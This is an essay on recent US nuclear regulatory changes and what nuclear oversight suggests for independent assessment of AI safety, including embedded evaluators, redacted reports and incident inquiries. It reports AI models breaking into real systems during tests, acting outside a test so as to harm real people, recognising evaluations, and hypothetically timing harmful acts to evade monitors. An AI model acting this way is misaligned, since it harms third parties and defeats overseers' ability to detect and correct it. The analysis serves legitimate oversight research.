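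### Fewer people and more work

More than 400 people left the NRC in 2025 and only 63 joined, according to Greenwald (2026), who leads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors. The agency started the year with the equivalent of about 2,800 full-time employees, so its net loss was about 12 percent. Many who left were senior people with more than ten years' experience. The NRC also lost its general counsel and its most senior staff manager.

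The agency asked for money to employ 2,606 people in 2027, 7 percent fewer than its 2026 budget allowed. By Greenwald's figures, roughly 2,460 remained at the end of 2025, so the NRC would still have room to hire, but new employees would take years to replace the experience it lost. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a House subcommittee that giving the staff more work and tighter deadlines with fewer resources was "an unsustainable dynamic", as Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026) reports. All five commissioners agreed at the hearing that independence was critical to the future of nuclear power.

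### Votes and drafts the public can no longer see

NRC staff used to publish the draft rules they sent to the commissioners. Each commissioner then voted in writing and explained the vote. Greenwald reports that the staff's drafts and the commissioners' votes are no longer public, for both proposed and final rules. A participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion warned that the votes might stay secret for 20 or 25 years.

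People can still read a proposed rule, comment on it and see the NRC's response, as they can with other agencies whose rules the White House reviews. But they cannot see who changed the rule before the NRC published it. If the staff recommended a strict limit and the NRC published a looser one, the text would not show whether the commissioners had disagreed with the staff on technical grounds or the White House had insisted on the change.

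Nieh's assurance that the NRC makes its own decisions is therefore hard to check. In the dispute over Davis-Besse, the NRC had kept too few records for congressional auditors to tell whether it had acted reasonably. Now the records may exist, but outsiders cannot read them. Japan, by contrast, has become more open since 2012 by filming its regulators' meetings with power companies.

Some supporters of nuclear power have also objected. In September 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance welcomed many of the NRC's proposals in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, but called for "much greater transparency". It asked the agency to publish the staff's drafts and the commissioners' votes, and to explain what the steering committee does.

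Two weeks later, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked for much of the same material in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They also asked for every formal objection that staff had filed against the new rules, with the managers' replies. Their most useful question was what results would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed, because an answer given in advance would help outsiders judge the agency later.

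Congress may get more of these records in 2027. August reports that Democrats won control of both houses in November 2026 and will lead the committees that oversee the NRC from January. Members of both parties have also supported change. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six bills on nuclear regulation, including some on staffing and transparency, that a House committee approved unanimously in September.

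### The new reactor rules

Kaptur and Murray counted 27 separate rulemakings under Executive Order 14300, affecting 47 regulations. The table shows the main changes for reactors.

| Subject | Main changes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and siting | Licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20; more flexible emergency planning; more freedom to build near towns | Proposed in July; final version expected in December |
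| Radiation protection | No general duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | Proposed in July |
| Further reactor rules | Earthquake design, new requirements for existing plants, reporting of problems | Proposed in September; comments closed on 9 November |
| Government test reactors | Companies can use their data and approvals in applications | Final rule in October |
| Contested hearings | Most cases to take about a year, the simplest about six months | Final rule in October |
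| Outside expert committee | Reviews limited mainly to new designs and significant safety issues | Final rule announced in November |

In April the commissioners expected to complete the rewrite by Trump's deadline of 23 November. But by August the NRC planned to publish the final licensing rule in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). PolicyRisk's *NRC Revives 'Department of War' for Faster Nuclear Reactor Approvals* gives a closing date for public comments on the September proposal that would have left the NRC only two weeks before the deadline.

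The NRC (2026) says its July licensing proposal, which runs to more than 550 pages, draws on decades of operating experience and makes room for new types of reactor. Some of the changes have a clear rationale. A very small reactor holds much less radioactive material than a large one, so it may not need the ten-mile evacuation zone that the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island. But a smaller zone protects people only if the estimate of the worst likely release is right.

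Owners could also change some of their methods of safety analysis without first asking the NRC, if they had an acceptable programme for testing them. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes this as a shift towards owner-led evaluations. The change would save time, but the NRC would depend more on the owners' honesty and competence. Japan's regulator missed the fraud at Hamaoka after examining the owner's method without repeating the calculations.

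The September proposal would change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants and how defects and non-emergency events are reported, both matters on which the inquiries of 1979 had criticised the NRC. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists both changes, along with less routine paperwork and a more risk-based approach to earthquake design. Nieh said the rules would keep strong safety margins. Fewer reports would free engineers for more useful work, but regulators also learn about larger problems from the small ones that plants report.

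The proposal on radiation has caused the most public argument. Plants must currently keep doses below a legal limit and reduce them further wherever reasonably achievable. The NRC wants to replace the second duty with specific actions at set dose levels. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying that this removes ambiguity and leaves the dose standards unchanged. The industry says it will continue to keep doses low, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, even if they stay below the limit.

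Nieh's statement needs a qualification because, as Kaptur and Murray point out, plants could ask for higher public dose limits in certain circumstances, and workers' doses could be averaged over several years. The ordinary limits would stay the same, but there would be more exceptions. People who had heard only that the standards were not changing might feel misled when they learned about them.

The NRC has also revised its system for rating plants and its procedure for staff who disagree with a decision, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). Both systems date from the decades after Three Mile Island, when inquiries kept finding that warnings had not reached the people who could act on them. So many changes at once will make it difficult to tell which one caused any later improvement or decline in safety.

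### Electricity for artificial intelligence

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that AI companies' demand for electricity is weakening nuclear regulation. Guerra and Khlaaf wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power from nuclear energy by 2028, which would take at least 5 to 50 large reactors, but a large reactor often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf think this gap has led companies and governments to press for lower safety standards and rushed reviews. They also say AI companies have invested in some of the nuclear firms that would supply them, which could create conflicts of interest.

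They also worry about companies that use AI to write licensing documents. They think engineers learn something by working out why a plant is safe that they may not learn by editing generated text. The concern is reasonable because a fluent document can hide a gap in understanding. But they go too far in calling it impossible for AI to speed up licensing while preserving the purpose of licensing. Engineers can still check a draft and answer questions about it, and AI models have improved considerably since the report came out.

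Guerra and Khlaaf warn that a loss of safety could cause "irreversible distrust" of nuclear technology. Japan's experience partly supports them. Opposition to nuclear power grew sharply there after 2011, but by 2026 a small majority supported restarting reactors.

Nieh cites AI and data centres as reasons for urgency, so there is little dispute that they have added to the pressure on the NRC. He disputes that the agency has lowered its standards in response. Some of the pressure predates the AI boom, since companies had complained about slow licensing for years. One participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion thought certain start-ups that were not working with the NRC, and their backers, were behind the May 2025 orders, while developers such as TerraPower were happy with the agency.

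Lyman told Camacho that the government was testing a theory, popular in Silicon Valley, that overregulation had held nuclear power back. He blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing instead. If he is right, looser rules will produce few extra reactors, and they can hardly produce many by 2028 in any case.

The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* also objects to Trump telling the NRC to consult the Energy and Defense Departments about radiation limits, because it says both have an interest in faster AI adoption and lack relevant experience. The concern about their interest is fair, but the claim of inexperience is doubtful because the Energy Department had applied its own radiation standards for decades. In January 2026, the department dropped its requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, partly to advance its discussions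 with the NRC about the NRC doing the same.

### Support for nuclear power and trust in the NRC

Gallup (2026) interviewed about 1,000 American adults by telephone in March 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points.

| Opinion | Earlier result | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The country should put more emphasis on nuclear power | 32% (2019), 39% (2021) | 46% |
| The country should put less emphasis on it | 35% (2019), 28% (2021) | 25% |
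| In favour of a nuclear plant in their area | 40% (2007) | 45% |
| Opposed to a nuclear plant in their area | 59% (2007) | 53% |

If the 2021 poll had a similar margin of error, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 5.7 points (the square root of 4² + 4²). The rise from 39 to 46 percent is therefore probably real, but the rise in support for a local plant since 2007 could be due to chance. Sixty-one percent of men wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 31 percent of women. The gap between Republicans (50 percent) and Democrats (41 percent) was much smaller.

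The changes at the NRC may have harmed public opinion despite these results. Gallup's table has no results between 2021 and 2026 for the question on emphasis, so support could have peaked before 2025 and then fallen. Gallup also conducted the poll before the NRC proposed most of its new reactor rules. People may want more nuclear power because they worry about electricity prices or the climate, whatever they think of the regulator.

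Gallup did not ask about trust in the NRC. Greenwald writes that the agency has enjoyed strong public trust for decades, but she cites no survey. She, Whitehouse and several of the former officials warn that a loss of independence could damage public confidence, but none of them cites a poll in which trust in the NRC has fallen. Many Americans may not know that the commissioners' votes used to be public, and might learn this only when investigators asked to see the votes after an accident.

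## What nuclear experience offers the public assessment of AI safety

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, gave six outside evaluators much the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. The evaluators work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Three weeks later METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

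People outside AI companies are in much the same position as the residents of Middletown in 1980, who had to decide whose account of the reactor to believe. Several practices from nuclear regulation now have rough counterparts in AI, though most of the AI versions depend on the companies' consent.

### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with working access inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. Until recently, outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its public release, by which time the company might have been using it internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models and responds to trouble, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo wants to do this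 work itself, so it has an interest in the argument. But the NRC learned a similar lesson at Three Mile Island, where its inspector had finished an inspection shortly before the accident without examining any equipment.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. NRC inspectors, by comparison, rely on fees from the plants they inspect, but the law requires plant owners to pay those fees, and the owners cannot choose their inspectors or send them away.

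OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only within categories agreed in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs to one of them.

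| | NRC resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The NRC | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor |
| What they may see | The plant, its records and its daily work | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope |
| Who controls publication | The NRC | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
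| What can follow a serious finding | The NRC can fine the owner or order a shutdown | METR can publish it | The assessors can publish it |

A month before Anthropic announced these terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them. He also quoted METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The NRC limits how long its inspectors stay at a plant and discourages them from socialising with its employees, partly to prevent this kind of closeness.

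METR's access to Anthropic can be useful even though, as Gyges rightly says, METR cannot force the company to do anything. In 2026 METR sent staff to attack the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies, and discovered that nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since begun to monitor those runs for its most capable models. The NRC does have legal powers, but they did not help at Millstone in 1993, when regional managers overruled an inspector who wanted to shut down a leaking reactor.

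### What the companies remove

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's entire text. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, they had seen only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

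The assessment of Anthropic's research speed went much deeper, and the company redacted much more of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an account of the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR also listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know they are relying on METR's judgement but cannot test it.

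A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to justify the cuts. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Some of this secrecy has a serious safety reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the danger that METR was studying. But that is a better argument against publishing the material than against letting a few legislators read it in confidence.

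METR had also seen the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

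The missing uncertainty matters more than the trivial difference between 1.97 and two. Outside reviewers took about three years to correct the impression given by the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*, while METR corrected Anthropic's wording within about three months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a reader who saw only the word "low" would not have known that the warning might be due.

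Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would let other scientists form their own views and make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. It would also help rival companies learn from each other's safety work, since they can rarely share details in private.

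### Who investigates an AI incident

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used AI to search for such cases in about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.

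That search missed a group of records. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material to show METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. It had apparently been honest the first time, but its search had not been good enough. Anthropic discovered the gap because it had to prepare evidence for an outsider, and it did so before METR had started work.

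Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. This account is franker than the one Metropolitan Edison gave in 1979, but the company was investigating itself, as TEPCO did in 2012. Anthropic decided where to look and which cases were serious, and it used its own model to help. It has since signed an agreement with an outside investigator.

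Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case on 4 August. It had asked a Claude model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report by the institute, so readers could compare two accounts of the same events. However, the institute also had to explain its own conduct, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does as standard practice.

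None of these investigators had the powers of the Kemeny Commission or the Diet commission. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, but an evaluator can tell legislators only what the companies have let it see and repeat. The Diet commission had to use its legal power to obtain proof that utilities had helped write the blackout rule, because ordinary requests had failed. The British committee's request to Anthropic has also failed so far, and the committee has not used legal power to pursue it.

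A national inquiry would be out of proportion to incidents that did far less damage than a meltdown, but near misses are often the least harmful way to learn of a danger. At Davis-Besse in 1977, nobody was hurt and the core survived, but the NRC's published description left out a mistake by the operators. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake 18 months later and wrecked the reactor. A small permanent body that could demand records after an AI near miss would address such omissions before a disaster.

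### The government as promoter and examiner

The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the NRC. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system, although the order disclaims one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of one of its models at the government's request.

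The Commerce Department also has the job of promoting American business, which gives it the same kind of dual role as the Atomic Energy Commission and the ministry that housed NISA. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that the department will act against a leading company, so a dual role does not always produce leniency. But it leaves outsiders unsure whether officials removed the models because they were dangerous or for some commercial or political purpose.

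The government could reduce that suspicion by publishing its tests and standards, but The Information reported in November 2026 that it would not (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some test results should stay secret because they would help attackers. That reason does not apply to the criteria for withdrawing a model, and the NRC has long published the equivalent for reactors. Unless those criteria are public, people can learn very little about whether a model is safe from its return to the market.

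Surveys suggest that neither the US government nor AI companies began with much public trust. Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 62 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a 25-country survey Pew published later that year, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

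These questions are more useful than most nuclear polls because they concern trust in the overseer rather than support for the technology. But they did not cover independent evaluators, and Pew asked them before the incidents and the testing framework of 2026.

### Staff who disagree

NRC employees can file a formal objection that managers must answer, although in 2002 only about half of the staff thought it was safe to speak up. The best-known objections at AI companies have come from people who were leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterward and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

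Some employees have spoken publicly about the risks while staying at their companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk. These judgments are consistent because the first concerns future systems. A company's risk report on its current models would give the public only the second judgment.

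The nuclear cases count against the advice of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who in October urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. An engineer inside Millstone recognised the refuelling violations, and a report through a legal whistleblowing channel exposed the fraud at Hamaoka. Resignations attract attention and deprive a company of skilled staff, but evaluators who visit a company would find much less if nobody inside was willing to tell them where to look.

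### What a rating of "low" rests on

Reactor risk estimates rest on known physics, component failure rates and operating experience, so critics can find the number they dispute and recalculate. AI companies usually express catastrophic risk in words. In an early example, a 2025 Anthropic report reviewed by METR (2025) described the risk as "very low but not negligible". Two people could agree with that phrase while one means a chance of 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000.

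The evidence behind such a rating can be thin. In February 2026 Anthropic rated as very low the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had given the reassuring answer and had been chosen at random, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could have disagreed, because a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5 percent chance of including none of those who disagreed.

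METR (2026) also objected to the survey's wording and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It concluded that the company's evidence did not support the rating. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported that conclusion. The Lewis review group had likewise faulted the calculations in the *Reactor Safety Study* without claiming that its estimate was too low.

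AI developers have an advantage over reactor engineers because they can repeat a dangerous test many times. The British institute's result was 9 runs in 43, or 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. A few hundred more runs would narrow that interval considerably. But the rate applies to one model on one task, with its cyber safeguards switched off and an open internet connection, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in an office.

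The choice of what to count matters as much for AI incidents as it did for meltdowns. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. Its last search confirmed four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger pool contained a great many records in which no such incident could have happened.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that an early version of a new Claude model considered whether it was being tested in 96 percent of cases in one alignment test. People, unlike pumps, sometimes behave better when they are watched, and the NRC's examinations at Three Mile Island were a poor guide to how operators would act in an emergency. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test,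 more testing of the same kind will make the estimate of its behaviour more precise but not more accurate.

### Adapting the reactor method

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to quantify the risks of AI. Unlike a power plant, a large AI model cannot yet be divided into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its developers never listed. The paper compares assessing such a model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

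Their method therefore starts with a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. The assessor asks what harm each could lead to and traces the steps in between, working forwards from the model and backwards from the harm. The assessor then assigns each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, usually a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

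The numbers come from tests of the model, examination of its internal workings, experience with similar systems, and expert judgement guided by reference examples. They depend on expert judgement much more than the numbers for a reactor do.

An invented example shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose an AI agent attempts a harmful action in somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 tasks, and a monitoring system misses between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of these attempts. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives

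(1/100,000) × (1/1,000) = 1 in 100 million, and

(1/10,000) × (1/100) = 1 in 1 million.

For a company that runs a million tasks a day, this means an undetected harmful action between once every 100 days and once a day. That range would be wide for a reactor, but it still gives the company reason to expect such actions and plan for them.

The multiplication also assumes that the attempts and the misses are independent. If the model can tell when the monitor is likely to miss something, and acts only then, nearly every attempt will go undetected. At the higher attempt rate, the company would face about 100 undetected actions a day instead of one. Critics found the same common-cause problem in the *Reactor Safety Study*, although a wiring fire, unlike the model's actions, is not deliberately timed.

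The main benefit of the bands is that outsiders could see which assumption produced a rating of "low" and argue with it. They could not do this if the company redacted the assumptions. Even with the bands, AI estimates would be less reliable than reactor estimates, which were themselves disputed for decades.

### How far the comparison holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races and treaties, and only one of her four categories covers domestic safety regulation. She lists the usual objections to the analogy, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, develops quickly and unpredictably, and depends heavily on private organisations. People also disagree about what AI's risks are.

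The speed of AI development is probably the greatest practical difficulty. The NRC aims to finish rating a single inspection finding within 255 days. In 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in less time than that, so a regulator working at the NRC's pace would often be judging a model that the company had already replaced. Fast change makes embedded evaluators more useful, since they can follow a model while the company is still training it. It also makes a good safety record weaker evidence, because much of the record belongs to older models.

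A safe AI model is harder to define than a safe reactor because AI models have many uses. Reactor regulators mostly try to prevent one kind of event, the release of radioactive material, and core damage is a measurable step towards it. An AI model may write software, give medical advice and carry out research, and it can fail in a different way at each task. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face as saying that a model's abilities also depend on the software around it, so a weaker model may outperform a stronger one. She also warns that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

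The number of developers is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for the most capable systems. The NRC supervises about a hundred reactors with many owners. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for a joint exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But these four companies volunteered, and a developer in another country could decline, whereas reactor owners cannot opt out of NRC supervision.

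Harm from AI is also much harder for the public to see. Near Three Mile Island, residents with Geiger counters could check the official readings. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but the records of what a model does inside a company stay there. Anthropic itself did not learn of the January break-in until August.

The nuclear comparison is stronger because expertise in both fields is concentrated in the companies. Japan's old regulators relied on the utilities' expertise, and AI evaluators and officials depend on AI companies for models, data and often experienced colleagues.

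Hatz answers these objections by arguing that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can provide concepts and warnings about approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This argument is persuasive for warnings but weaker as a defence of copying an institution, because the differences between nuclear power and AI then determine whether the copy will work.

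### Liability and insurance

The law could also give companies a financial reason to produce better evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare AI with civilian nuclear power and three other fields. They note that American courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio, although few tugboats had one. A voluntary AI safety standard could therefore gain legal force once a court treats it as reasonable practice.

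Some argue that openness should be in a company's own interest because documenting its safety decisions will reduce its liability. Japan's experience suggests that the threat of liability can also discourage openness. Fear of lawsuits led power companies there to oppose safety rules and some TEPCO departments to fight a frank reform plan. Documentation protects a careful company but creates evidence against one with something to hide, so a purely voluntary system would tend to miss the companies that most need checking.

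The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The cap is tied to the insurance available and helps victims receive money quickly, but it does not limit the damage itself. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies something similar in return for certified safety practices. Certification would then have to require more than compliance with regulations, because the Kemeny Commission found that the NRC and the nuclear industry had mistaken compliance for safety.

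In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers could do part of a regulator's job. An insurer that must pay for a catastrophe has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and fund safety research. But insurance also makes companies less careful, and some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout thinks the benefits could outweigh these problems for rare catastrophes if the law required the main AI developers to buy cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally one they owned together. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the article.

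He also expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of every developer, including the careful ones. American utilities reached the same conclusion in 1979 and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A shared insurer would have a similar motive and more financial leverage. It would probably keep its findings confidential, as the utilities' institute does, so it might make AI safer without giving the public more reason to believe that AI is safer.
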